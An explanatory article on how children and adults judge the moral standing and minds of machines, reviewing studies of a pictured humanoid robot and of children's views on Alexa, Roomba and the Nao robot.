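# Do people's judgments of moral standing differ between humanoid robots, chatbots and voice assistants?

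## What moral standing is and why the type of AI might matter

An entity has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that anyone who mistreats it wrongs it. Most people assume that babies and adults have moral standing, and many extend it to animals. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have it. Psychologists studying this set that disagreement aside and examine what people believe. They ask children and adults whether it is wrong to push, hit or insult a machine, and try to find out which features of the machine influence their answers.

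Much of this research concerns robots with faces and limbs. In *The minds of machines*, a study of children's beliefs about household technology, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) point out that most earlier work with children used expensive, specialised robots with human-like or animal-like features. Few families own such robots, and they are more likely to own a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, which has no face or limbs, or to use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which has no body. If people judge these systems differently from humanoid robots (machines with human-shaped bodies), findings about humanoid robots are a poor guide to how people regard the AI they use.

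### Moral standing and moral agency

An entity has moral standing, as the term is usually defined, if there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake (*The Grounds of Moral Status*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An animal has it, for instance, if there is some reason to avoid making it suffer that does not depend on how the suffering affects anyone else. Philosophers also call this moral status or moral considerability, and many psychologists call it moral patiency.

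Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, contrasts a person with a painting. Someone might have a duty not to destroy either, but nobody can wrong a painting, and the duty not to destroy it exists for the sake of the people who own or enjoy it.

People can have reasons to spare a robot that don't concern the robot's own sake, just as they can have reasons not to damage a painting. The robot may be expensive or belong to a neighbour. They may also worry, as Kant did about cruelty to animals, that someone who gets used to mistreating a lifelike thing will go on to mistreat people. None of these reasons gives the robot moral standing, so when a participant says only that kicking a robot is wrong, the researcher cannot tell whether the participant means wrong for the robot's sake or for someone else's. The psychologists Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom asked children whether it was "okay" to mistreat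 a robot, and they acknowledge in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025) that they cannot tell whether the children had the robot's own sake in mind.

Legal standing is different from moral standing. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia in October 2017, but that did not settle whether switching Sophia off would wrong it.

Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong and to bear responsibility for it. *Moral agents* (Haksar, 1998) describes moral agents as accountable for at least some of their conduct and therefore open to praise and blame. A five-month-old baby has moral standing but is not a moral agent. Someone who pulls the baby's hair wrongs the baby, but the baby is not to blame for pulling someone's hair.

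Haksar doubts that anything could be a moral agent without having moral standing, unless one uses "moral agency" in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. This exception matters for research on AI because people might blame a machine for an accident and still see nothing wrong with scrapping it. Evidence that people blame an AI is therefore not evidence that they grant it moral standing.

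### How people perceive minds

Someone who thinks a baby can feel pain but a car cannot has a reason to treat them differently. Psychologists use the term mind perception for the mental capacities people attribute to something, whether or not it has them. The most influential account is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), published in *Science*.

The three psychologists built an online survey around 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. Each respondent chose one topic, such as the capacity to feel pain, and compared all 78 pairs of characters on a five-point scale. For example, they judged whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more able to feel pain. Eighteen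 topics were mental capacities and six were personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, most of them white and Christian, who had found the survey through links on other websites.

From these answers they calculated an average score for each character on each capacity. They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together capacities on which the same characters tend to score high or low. It produced two dimensions:

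- **Experience** is the perceived capacity to feel. It covered 11 capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- **Agency** is the perceived capacity to plan, remember, control oneself and act. It covered seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Agency here means a set of perceived abilities, and a respondent can think something has them without holding it responsible for anything. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%.

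Some capacities belong much more clearly to one dimension than others do. The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* lists each capacity's loadings, which show how closely it follows each dimension, with a maximum of 1. Hunger loaded at 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control showed almost exactly the reverse pattern. Consciousness, however, loaded at 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and thought loaded at 0.68 on experience and 0.73 on agency. Calling a chatbot "conscious", or saying that it "thinks", therefore does not clearly place it on either dimension. Questions about hunger, fear and pain show more clearly whether people believe that a machine can feel.

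Respondents rated the robot Kismet much higher on agency than on experience. They saw a photograph and read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot, able to pick up social signals by sight and sound and to reply with its gaze, face, posture and vocal babbles. According to the summary by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Kismet scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and at about the level of a dead person on experience. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a blog post for Econlib (2017), reads the original study's chart as putting Kismet even lower on experience, below the dead woman and virtually at zero. A baby has the opposite profile, since people easily attribute sensations to it while recognising how little it can form intentions and act on them (Theriault and Young, 2014).

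Caplan concludes that most people do not think the robot Kismet is conscious at all, but the data do not support so strong a claim. Respondents only compared characters with one another, so they had no way to say that Kismet felt nothing. Gray and colleagues then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, so a score near zero means that Kismet came at or near the bottom of the 13 characters.

The personal judgments connect perceptions of mind to morality. One survey asked respondents which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and at 0.22 with experience. Another survey asked respondents to imagine that they had to harm one of the two, and their answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and at 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency is linked to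 moral agency, and so to responsibility, while perceived experience is linked to moral standing, and so to rights. As an example of the link to moral standing, Kurt Gray said in the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) that people who see the man in a vegetative state as having feelings will feel that it is wrong to withdraw life support, while those who do not will have fewer qualms.

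If the claim holds for machines in general, people should be more willing to blame a robot like Kismet than to protect it. The claim is tentative, though. The harm question asked "which one would it be more painful for you to harm?", which measures the respondent's own reluctance. Someone can hate the idea of smashing a family heirloom without believing that it has moral standing. Protection was also linked to agency, since the wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both dimensions. The correlations rest on only 13 characters and cannot show that perceived experience causes moral concern. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) replicated the two dimensions but argues that they describe how people compare different beings, not how people divide up mental life itself.

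The survey also cannot be used to compare types of AI, because it included only one machine, Kismet, which babbled but could not hold a conversation. The survey took place some 15 years before the release of ChatGPT.

### The machines and the cues they offer

People cannot observe a mind directly, so they judge by what they can see and hear. Flanagan and colleagues draw on earlier research to list the cues that lead people to treat something as an agent: a face, movement that starts by itself and seems to have a goal, communication, and responses to what others do. Machines differ in which of these cues they have.

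Nao, a humanoid robot common in research, is 58 cm tall and has legs, arms, a torso and a head with eyes and a mouth. Programmers can make it move by itself and interact with people in real time. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is a low cylinder without eyes or limbs, but it moves around a room on its own and changes course when something is in the way. Alexa can't move by itself, and its only human feature is its voice, which has the rhythm and intonation of human speech. It answers questions, tells jokes and thanks children for speaking politely. A chatbot offers little besides language, but it can produce a lot of it, including talk about feelings.

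| Machine | Example | Human shape | Self-propelled movement | Language | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Nao | Yes | Yes | Yes, spoken | People and surroundings |
| Robot vacuum | Roomba | No | Yes | No | Obstacles |
| Voice assistant | Alexa | No | No | Yes, spoken | Spoken requests |
| Chatbot | ChatGPT | No | No | Yes, written or spoken | Messages |

Comparisons between these products are hard to interpret because the products differ in several ways at once. If people grant more moral standing to Nao than to Alexa, the reason could be Nao's shape or its movement. Alexa and ChatGPT both use language and lack a human shape, but they differ in how much they can say and how people usually encounter them. Alexa also often speaks from a loudspeaker that someone could drop or break, so it is not entirely without a body. Familiarity varies too, since a child may have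 grown up with Alexa but never encountered a Nao.

### Three possible answers

In a 2025 paper, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom report experiments with children and adults on a pictured robot. They note that the robot was humanoid, unlike chatbots such as ChatGPT, and predict that children's judgments of the minds and moral standing of AI will therefore "likely vary across specific kinds of technology". They did not test a second kind of AI themselves. In support, they cite the study by Flanagan and colleagues, which covered Alexa, Roomba and Nao but no chatbot, and a 2023 paper by Ladak, Wilks and Anthis on taking the perspective of animals and artificial entities. They do not say which differences between technologies should matter or in which direction judgments should move, and at least three answers are possible.

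One view is that the body matters most. A humanoid robot has a face that can look hurt and limbs that someone can twist, and people may respond to these much as they would to a person's or an animal's. If so, we would expect people to grant the humanoid robot Nao more moral standing than Alexa or ChatGPT, however well those two converse. Giving a chatbot a humanoid body should also raise its standing, even if nothing else about it changes. Studies of humanoid robots would then overstate people's concern for AI without bodies.

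Alternatively, people may judge moral standing by perceived mind, especially perceived experience, as Gray and colleagues' results suggest. A body would then matter only as evidence of a mind, and other evidence could replace it. *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) proposes that human-looking robots unnerve people because their appearance prompts people to see a capacity to feel. It suggests that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might therefore have the same effect without looking human. Ladak and colleagues also think it plausible that people would attribute more experience and moral standing to a chatbot that expresses emotion than to one that does not. If so, people might grant more moral standing to an expressive chatbot than to a humanoid robot that shows no emotion.

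People may also treat all AI as one category. Reinecke and colleagues note that people may rank humanoid robots below humans merely because robots are not human, however sophisticated they are. They also mention "substratism", a prejudice against AI because it is not made of biological material. If such attitudes dominate, a face or a fluent voice should make little difference, and findings about one type of AI should apply to the others.

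The economists Caplan and Robin Hanson disagreed over this point when they discussed Kismet's scores. Caplan observed that every living biological character had scored at the midpoint or higher on experience, while Kismet had scored close to nothing, and he expected people to give a future artificial mind low ratings too. In *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson denied that "robot" is a useful category for such predictions. He thought that respondents had correctly judged Kismet to be bad at most of the listed capacities, and that they would rate a more capable machine higher. One robot in a survey of 13 characters cannot settle the matter, because Kismet was both artificial and limited. A survey would need to include several machines that differ in what they appear able to do.

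All three answers can be partly true. People might place every machine far below every animal, as the single-category answer implies, and still rank machines by how much each seems to feel. The effects of body and perceived mind are especially hard to separate, because a human face may raise a machine's moral standing by making people think it has a mind. To separate them, a researcher has to vary the body and measure perceived experience in the same study, then check whether the body still affects moral standing among machines that people think feel equally. The answer may also differ between children and adults.

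## Children's and adults' judgments of a pictured humanoid robot

Reinecke and colleagues ran four experiments, three with children and one with adults, each comparing a humanoid robot in a picture story with a human boy and a toy bear. Adults generally denied that the robot could feel anything or suffer harm. Children were much more willing to believe both, though older children were less willing than younger ones.

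### Pushing and insulting Drew

The first experiment involved 116 children aged 4 to 13, with an average age of just under 8. Each child looked at cartoon pictures on an iPad and heard about a character called Drew. For some children Drew was a boy, for others a robot and for others a toy bear, but the story was otherwise the same. In one scene a boy pushed Drew onto the ground, and in another a boy called Drew a mean name. After each scene the experimenter asked whether this had hurt Drew, whether the boy had meant to do it and whether he should get in trouble.

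In a separate part of the session, children answered questions about eight of Drew's mental capacities, which the researchers took from the survey by Gray and colleagues. Four measured agency (self-control, memory, communication and planning) and four measured experience (anger, fear, hunger and happiness).

Each question began as a yes-or-no question. If a child said that Drew could feel angry, for example, the experimenter asked whether Drew could feel "a teeny bit", "a little bit" or "a lot" angry. The researchers scored "no" as 0 and the other answers as 1, 2 and 3, so an average of 2 corresponds to "a little bit".

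On agency, the children rated the robot almost as high as the boy (2.19 against 2.26) and far above the bear (0.90). They credited the robot with less experience than the boy, but its average of 1.75 was still close to "a little bit". Their ratings of how much the push or insult had hurt Drew averaged 2.40 when Drew was the robot and 2.78 when Drew was the boy, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). They wanted about the same punishment for a boy who mistreated a robot (2.43) as for one who mistreated another boy (2.58), and less for one who mistreated a bear (1.56). They thought he had acted about equally deliberately in all three cases, so the lighter punishment for mistreating the bear wasn't because they thought it was an accident.

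Answers about experience varied widely around the average of 1.75. The standard deviation was 1.32, which is close to the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 3, so many of the individual answers must have been "no" or "a lot" rather than something in between.

The bear's ratings make the robot's scores harder to interpret. Children rated the harm to the bear at 2.04, slightly above "a little bit", although few people would expect a seven-year-old to believe that a toy suffers. In an earlier conference paper on the same children, *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2021) report that the harm ratings of the robot and the bear did not differ significantly either (p = 0.055). The robot's harm rating lay between the other two without clearly differing from either. In their yes-or-no answers, the children did not distinguish between the boy,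 the robot and the bear on harm or punishment. Differences appeared only when the researchers took the degrees into account.

One explanation is that the children were pretending. Children's books are full of toy bears with feelings, and a child may answer questions about Drew as if he were a character in one. In the conference paper, Reinecke and colleagues reply that children answered similarly about the boy, whose feelings they surely took seriously, and may have thought the same of the robot. This is not very convincing, because a child can be serious about a boy and still play along about a bear or a robot. The children's different answers about the robot and the bear are better evidence against pure pretence. They gave the robot more than twice as much agency as the bear and wanted a harsher punishment for the boy who mistreated the robot.

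The first experiment could not show how these judgments change with age. The researchers had recruited the children for a different study and had not aimed for equal numbers at each age, so only one child was 13. They found no difference between the 72 children under nine and the 44 older ones in how they rated harm across the three characters, but the groups may have been too small to reveal one.

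### The same stories with adults

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the same pictures and questions to 156 US adults (average age 34) recruited through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. The table shows how the two groups rated Drew, from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

| Group and rating | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
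| Children: harm | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: harm | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults accepted that the robot could remember, plan and communicate to some degree, but they rated its experience at 0.34, about the same as the bear's. They also thought the push or the insult had hurt the robot no more than it had hurt the bear. As Gray and colleagues would predict, adults who credited Drew with more experience also thought he had suffered more, but their ratings of his agency were not reliably related to how much they thought he had suffered.

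Some of the gap between children and adults may come from how each group approached the stories. Adults rated the harm to the boy about half a point lower than children did, so they may have been less ready to say that a push or a mean name hurts anyone. They rated the harm to the bear 1.18 points lower than children did, which suggests that they were also less inclined to play along with a story about a toy. But they rated the harm to the robot 1.64 points lower, and neither tendency seems large enough to explain that whole difference.

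The adults thought the robot had suffered no more than the bear, yet they wanted its attacker punished more than the bear's. Their punishment ratings were 0.37 points lower for the robot's attacker than for the boy's, and 0.93 points lower for the bear's. They may have wanted the robot's attacker punished because a damaged robot is costly rather than for the robot's own sake, so these ratings are weak evidence that they grant it moral standing.

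### How the judgments change between 5 and 10

The third experiment aimed to find out when children start to judge more like adults. The researchers recruited enough children in each age group from 5 to 10 to detect a trend, 148 in total. Each child now heard about all three characters and could compare them.

The researchers also replaced the question about harm, because someone can believe that a robot suffers without caring that it does. They instead asked whether it was "okay" or "not okay" for the boy to push or insult Drew, and then how okay or not okay it was. They considered this a better test of moral standing, although a child might also say "not okay" because the robot is someone's property. To keep the session short, they asked about only two capacities for agency (self-control and telling right from wrong) and two for experience (hunger and fear).

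Averaged over all ages, the children found mistreating the robot more acceptable than mistreating the boy, but only by 0.31 points on the four-point scale. For the toy bear the difference was 1.14 points, so on this question the robot was much closer to the boy than to the bear. In the conference paper, which analyses almost the same sample, Reinecke and colleagues found that even children up to the age of six judged it worse to mistreat the boy than the robot, and worse to mistreat the robot than the bear.

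The gap between the boy and the robot grew with age on every measure. It widened by about 0.34 points a year for experience, 0.22 for agency and 0.10 for the acceptability of mistreatment. Between the ages of 5 and 10, this adds up to roughly 1.7 points for experience but only half a point for acceptability. Older children had therefore largely stopped believing that the robot could feel hunger or fear, but they were much slower to approve of pushing or insulting it. Perhaps they think pushing and name-calling are bad behaviour whoever the target is.

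Still, children who credited a character with more experience found it less acceptable to mistreat that character. Experience predicted these judgments more strongly than agency did (coefficients of 0.24 and 0.13), but the margins of error overlap, so the evidence that both are related to the judgments is stronger than the evidence that experience is more closely related.

The relationship could also run in the other direction. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* cites earlier findings that people who judge an act to be wrong become more likely to see its target as a victim with a mind. A child who dislikes the push may therefore decide that Drew was frightened. Reinecke and colleagues asked about both judgments but did not manipulate either, so their data cannot show which comes first.

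### Sharing tokens with a robot and a rock

Children can say that it is wrong to push a robot without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment Reinecke and colleagues gave 151 children aged 5 to 10 a chance to make a small sacrifice. Each child had four tokens, could give any number of them to Drew and could exchange the rest for a prize. This is a version of the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide something. The children decided separately for the boy, the robot, the bear and a fourth recipient, a rock.

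Children gave the boy and the robot each more tokens than the rock. These were the only differences that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. The researchers had predicted that the boy would receive the most tokens, followed by the robot and then by the bear and the rock. Donations to the boy and the robot did not differ significantly, but neither did donations to the robot and the bear. The lack of a significant difference between the boy and the robot is no good reason to think that children value them equally, since the same reasoning would imply that they value the toy bear as much as either.

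Donations also varied with age. Relative to what they gave the boy, children gave the robot about 0.12 fewer tokens with each year of age, although this trend was only just statistically significant. Children gave more to recipients they thought had more of a mind, even after the researchers controlled for which recipient it was. But this time agency and experience predicted giving about equally well (0.11 and 0.12), so the donations do not support the idea that experience matters more for moral standing.

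The tokens were also meant to show whether children were only pretending to care. A child who is pretending has no reason to give up part of a prize for a rock, yet some children did. The younger children also attributed a surprising amount of mental life to the rock. The researchers acknowledge that the game did not remove their doubts. They also note that the children made every decision in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous. Other studies have found that people share more with robots they find likeable or useful, so a donation can reflect something other than moral concern. The researchers had planned to play the game with adults too, but did not.

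### Other comparisons of robots with living things

*Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents, robots, and inanimate objects* (Sommer et al., 2019), an earlier study, found a similar ranking using a different method. It examined how children aged 4 to 10 reacted when someone placed a box over entities including a child, a dog, robots and lifeless objects. The children granted the robots some moral worth, less than living things but more than objects.

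Their results on age differ from those of Reinecke and colleagues. Older children found it more acceptable than younger children did to harm lifeless objects and an animal-shaped robot, but concern for the humanoid robot and for living things did not change with age. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured change. Reinecke and colleagues report that the gap between robot and boy widened with age, which could happen because children became stricter about harming the boy or more relaxed about harming the robot. The acts also differed, and children may see putting a box over a robot as milder or stranger than pushing it.

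The contrast between Sommer and colleagues' two kinds of robot matters more for whether findings carry over from one kind of AI to another. Both kinds had bodies that a child could have seen and touched. If children's concern declines with age for an animal-shaped robot but not for a humanoid one, it isn't safe to assume that either pattern holds for a chatbot, which has no body.

Unlike in those two studies, preschoolers in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* had to choose between saving a robot and saving a human, and they generally chose the human. However, when they rated how appropriate each rescue was, they rated saving the human as more appropriate only if both had behaved immorally beforehand, and rated the two rescues as equally appropriate if both had behaved well. The study did not measure whether the children thought the robot could suffer, so it is unclear whether they were considering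 its feelings or rewarding its good conduct.

### Repeating the experiments with a chatbot

Reinecke and colleagues based their warning about chatbots on the robot's human-like body, and some evidence suggests that body shape matters among robots. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of physical attacks on a spider-like, two-footed or humanoid robot. They concluded that a robot's likeness to humans determines whether people extend moral consideration to it. However, their questionnaires measured anger and social distance, not whether people thought someone had wronged the robot, and the study included no system without a body.

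The picture stories offer a hint that a body alone does not explain how children judged the robot. The toy bear also had a face and limbs, and the boy in the story could push it over just as easily, but children gave it less agency than the robot and found mistreating it more acceptable. They must have been responding to something else, probably their ideas about what robots can do. The only character without a face or limbs was the rock, and the researchers did not ask whether it was wrong to push or insult it.

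A chatbot version could not include the push, because a chatbot has no body to push to the ground. A researcher could substitute another act, such as deleting the chatbot, but children may not see deletion as a comparable harm. If they then rated the chatbot differently from the robot, the reason could be the act rather than the machine.

In their conference paper, Reinecke and colleagues note that the results of the first three experiments did not meaningfully differ depending on whether the robot was pushed or insulted. Children's concern for the robot therefore did not depend on a physical attack. Its body may still have mattered, because the picture showed its face and limbs when the boy insulted it. Researchers could use the same insult with a chatbot, which would give them a fair baseline for comparison.

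The pictures are harder to adapt for a chatbot. A drawing would probably have to show a phone or a computer, and children might then judge the device instead of the program. A cartoon face would solve this problem, but the researcher wants to study a machine without a face. Describing both machines only in words would treat them equally, although a child who hears the word "robot" may well imagine a humanoid one.

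Still pictures also leave out conversation, which is what chatbots do best. The story had to work for a toy bear as well as for a robot, so it didn't show the robot talking, and children had to rely on what they already believed about robots. This omission would matter more for a chatbot, which has little besides language to suggest a mind. A fair comparison would probably let children read or hear a conversation with the chatbot before judging it, and the robot would need to have the same conversation. Reinecke and colleagues recommend repeating their study with a robot that is physically present, and Kahn and colleagues (2012) had already studied children who met one.

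A researcher could easily keep the name Drew and the word "he" in a new study, but both may have encouraged children to think of the robot as a character. The bear had the same name and pronoun, which might help explain its high ratings. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* describes an experiment in which people hesitated more before striking a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had read a story about its preferences and experiences. Drew's introduction was much shorter than that story, but a study that compared a robot called Drew with a nameless chatbot would still confuse the effect of the name with the effect of the machine.

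Most of the questions would work for a chatbot without changes. Children can say whether a chatbot gets angry, remembers things or deserves to have its tormentor punished. The hunger question is harder to use because hunger requires a body that needs food, and it made up half of the experience score in the third and fourth experiments. A chatbot could score low on experience because children know it has no stomach, even if they think it can be afraid. It would be better to report the hunger and fear answers separately. The token game could also be used, though children might wonder how a chatbot would receive a token or what it would do with one.

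Adults rated the humanoid robot's experience at 0.34 out of 3, which leaves little room for a lower score. If they saw even less feeling in a chatbot, the difference on this scale would be tiny and easy to miss, whereas a study could easily detect a higher score, which an expressive chatbot might receive.

Children's ratings were nearer the middle of the scale and could move in either direction. Today's children might also answer differently, even about the robot. The first three experiments appeared in the 2021 conference paper, before ChatGPT was released, so none of the children in them had used it. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review of research on chatbots that, like ChatGPT, are built on large language models, identifies 12 studies in which children wavered between treating the chatbot as a peer who deserves respect and as an object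 they could manipulate. A child who wavers like this might give quite different ratings on different days. Asking children to explain their answers, as Reinecke and colleagues suggest for future studies of robots, would help show which attitude lies behind a rating.

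## Children's beliefs about Alexa, Roomba and the humanoid robot Nao

Reinecke and colleagues asked children about only one kind of AI, so they could not compare children's judgments of different kinds. Flanagan and colleagues asked each child about the voice assistant Alexa, the robot vacuum Roomba and the humanoid robot Nao. The children thought these machines had quite different minds, but they found it about equally wrong to hit or yell at any of them.

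### What the children saw and judged

The researchers recruited 127 children aged 4 to 11, with an average age of 7.5 and 15 to 19 children at each age. They recruited families at a science museum and through a laboratory database in a small city in the northeastern United States. About three-quarters of the children were white, and 91% of their main caregivers had a college degree. Most of the children (87%) had already encountered interactive technology such as smart speakers or toy robots. Families who visit a science museum may be unusually interested in machines, so children elsewhere might answer differently.

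Every child judged all three machines, in an order that varied between children. Before judging each machine, the child watched a 17- to 20-second video of it on an iPad. Roomba moved around a bedroom carpet and turned when it met furniture or a wall. Alexa, in a grey cylindrical speaker about 23 cm tall, answered a man's questions. Nao recited a passage from a film and gestured.

The experimenter then explained in one sentence what each machine does, and called each one a robot. Alexa was "a robot that answers people's questions". Children who would normally think of Alexa as a speaker may therefore have judged it more as they would a robot. The machines also differed in what they did in the videos, not only in shape. Alexa responded to a person, Roomba responded only to its surroundings, and Nao gave a performance. Flanagan and colleagues leave open whether children would have thought about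 Roomba more as they did about Alexa if they had seen it respond to someone's movements.

Ten questions asked children whether the machine gets hungry, feels pain, feels tickled, can get hurt, gets scared, gets upset, has feelings, thinks, knows good from bad, and chooses to move or talk. As in Reinecke and colleagues' experiments, a child who said yes then chose how much. The scores were 0 (no), 1 ("a little bit"), 2 ("a medium amount") and 3 ("a lot"). Three more questions asked whether it was okay to hit, yell at or neglect the machine. Their scale ran from 0 (okay) to 3 (not okay a lot), so a high score means that the child wanted to protect the machine.

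### Three clusters of beliefs

Like Gray and colleagues, Flanagan and colleagues used factor analysis to group the answers. If children who say Nao feels pain also tend to say it gets hungry, but their views on hitting Nao don't follow the same pattern, the analysis puts pain and hunger in one group and hitting in another. The researchers also analyzed the answers for each machine separately, so the groups reflect differences between children and not only between machines.

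They found three clusters:

- **Experience** covered getting scared (loading 0.77), feeling pain (0.76), getting hungry (0.75), getting upset, having feelings and feeling tickled.
- **Mind** covered thinking (0.66), knowing good from bad (0.58) and choosing to move or talk (0.50), and so roughly matches what Gray and colleagues called agency. Having feelings belonged to this cluster (0.49) almost as much as to experience (0.59).
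- **Moral treatment** covered hitting (0.73) and yelling (0.72).

The questions about neglect and about getting hurt did not fit well into any of the three clusters, which together accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

The third cluster suggests that children's views on how to treat a machine are partly independent of their views on its mind. The questions about hitting and yelling had loadings below 0.2 on the other two clusters. However, the third cluster contains only these two questions, and both asked children to choose between "okay" and "not okay" instead of yes and no. Questions can get similar answers just because they share a format. Flanagan and colleagues recommend that future research use one format throughout.

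The clusters also differed between machines, notably in where emotions belonged. For Nao, getting scared and getting upset grouped with hunger and pain, much as children connect people's emotions with their bodies. For Alexa, getting upset loaded 0.75 on mind and 0.29 on experience, and having feelings also shifted toward mind. The researchers conclude that children see Alexa roughly as an agent that thinks and feels but has no physical sensations. They compare this to how children think about God or spirits, which can also have thoughts without a body. For Roomba, having feelings and choosing to move both grouped with pain and hunger.

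A factor loading shows which answers go together, not how often children said yes. Answers about emotions could go together with other answers about Alexa's mind even if most children said Alexa has no emotions. The researchers had to compare average scores to find out how much of a mind children thought each machine had.

### How the three machines scored

For each machine, Flanagan and colleagues averaged the answers within each cluster. They also showed children pictures of a person and a computer and asked which one the machine was more like, on a scale from 0 (a lot like a computer) to 5 (a lot like a person).

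| Measure | Nao | Alexa | Roomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (0–3) | 0.83 | about 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mind (0–3) | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| Moral treatment (0–3) | 1.92 | 1.95 | 1.84 |
| Likeness to a person (0–5) | 2.08 | 1.07 | 0.95 |

Alexa's experience score in the table, about 0.42, is an estimate calculated from the reported test results. The accepted manuscript gives 0.83, the same as Nao's score, but this must be a misprint because the manuscript also reports that Alexa scored significantly lower than Nao.

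Nao scored higher on experience than both household devices, which did not differ significantly from each other. Nao and Alexa had similar scores on mind, both higher than Roomba's. Speech therefore seems to have mattered more than a human-like shape to whether children thought a machine could think. Children also rated Nao as more like a person than the other two, though its score of 2.08 still corresponds to "a little bit" like a computer.

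Even the highest scores for mind were low. Alexa averaged 1.06 out of 3, just above "a little bit", although *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter than Roomba, But Say Both Deserve Kindness*, a press release about the study from the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, says children gave it "high marks" for mental and emotional capabilities.

Another weakness of the comparison between Alexa and Roomba is that the researchers apparently averaged different questions for each machine, because the clusters differed. Roomba's mind score covered thinking and knowing good from bad, while Alexa's mind cluster also included getting upset and getting scared. Some of the 0.40-point gap could therefore come from the choice of questions. There is still support for a difference on individual capacities. According to the press release, children said that Alexa, but not Roomba, can think and gets upset when someone is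 mean to it.

### More mind, but no more protection

Children gave Alexa and Roomba almost the same scores for moral treatment (1.95 and 1.84), even though they attributed more mind to Alexa. This counts against the view that moral standing follows perceived mind. The results for Nao fit that view even less well. Children credited Nao with more than twice as much experience as Roomba, and Gray and colleagues linked experience to moral standing, but Nao's score for moral treatment was only 0.08 points higher than Roomba's.

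Nao has a face and limbs but scored slightly lower than Alexa, which has neither, so the results do not favour the view that the body matters most either. They fit best with the idea that children treat all these machines as one category when deciding how people should behave towards them.

Because finding no difference doesn't show that children judged the machines alike, the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size. The tests ruled out a difference of more than half a point between Nao and either household device. That margin is generous, since the researchers treated a 0.40-point gap between Alexa and Roomba in ratings of mind as a real difference. They also did not preregister the tests. Still, the largest gap in moral treatment was only 0.11 points, and a study that could detect a 0.40-point gap in ratings of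 mind would probably have detected a similar gap in moral treatment.

Flanagan and colleagues' results are evidence against a strong link between perceived experience and moral standing, but a weak link could easily have gone unnoticed. In Reinecke and colleagues' third experiment, each extra point of perceived experience went with roughly a quarter of a point more disapproval of mistreatment. If the link were equally strong in Flanagan and colleagues' study, Nao's lead of 0.48 points over Roomba on experience would raise its moral treatment score by about 0.12 points, which is close to the observed difference of 0.08 points.

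Among individual children, those who thought the machines could feel pain and have other experiences were also more inclined to say that the machines deserved moral treatment. But children who denied that a machine had any experiences still tended to say that hitting or yelling at it was at least a little wrong. Something other than perceived feeling must explain their disapproval, possibly respect for property, which some of the children mentioned.

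The children in this study did not judge hitting an ordinary object such as a lamp. If they had found that just as wrong, their answers about Alexa and Roomba would be little evidence about moral standing. Studies by Reinecke and colleagues and by Sommer and colleagues did include lifeless objects, and children in both were more protective of a humanoid robot than of those objects. This makes it less likely that children disapprove equally of hitting any object, but they may have been more protective of the robot because it costs more than a toy bear.

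A comparison of two machines with the same kind of body gives better evidence that perceived mind matters. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) describes an experiment in which Chernyak and Gary (2016) compared a robot dog that moved by itself with a remote-controlled one. Children aged 5 and 7 thought the self-moving dog had more emotions and physical experiences, and were more concerned about harm to it. Both machines were robot dogs, so their shape cannot explain the difference. The many other differences between Nao, Alexa and Roomba could have hidden a similar effect.

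Kushnir describes the two household devices more informally in the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Roomba is like your pet and Alexa is like your friend*. She says that Roomba reacts and perhaps even wants things, while children thought that Alexa could think, feel emotion and tell right from wrong. Comparing Alexa to a friend captures why children saw more of a mind in it. The pet comparison is less apt, because people usually believe that pets can feel pain, and Roomba scored close to zero on experience.

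As Reinecke and colleagues predicted, children's judgments of the machines' minds varied with the technology. But the children's views on hitting and yelling hardly varied, so the results do not support the prediction about moral standing.

### An unfamiliar robot and two familiar devices

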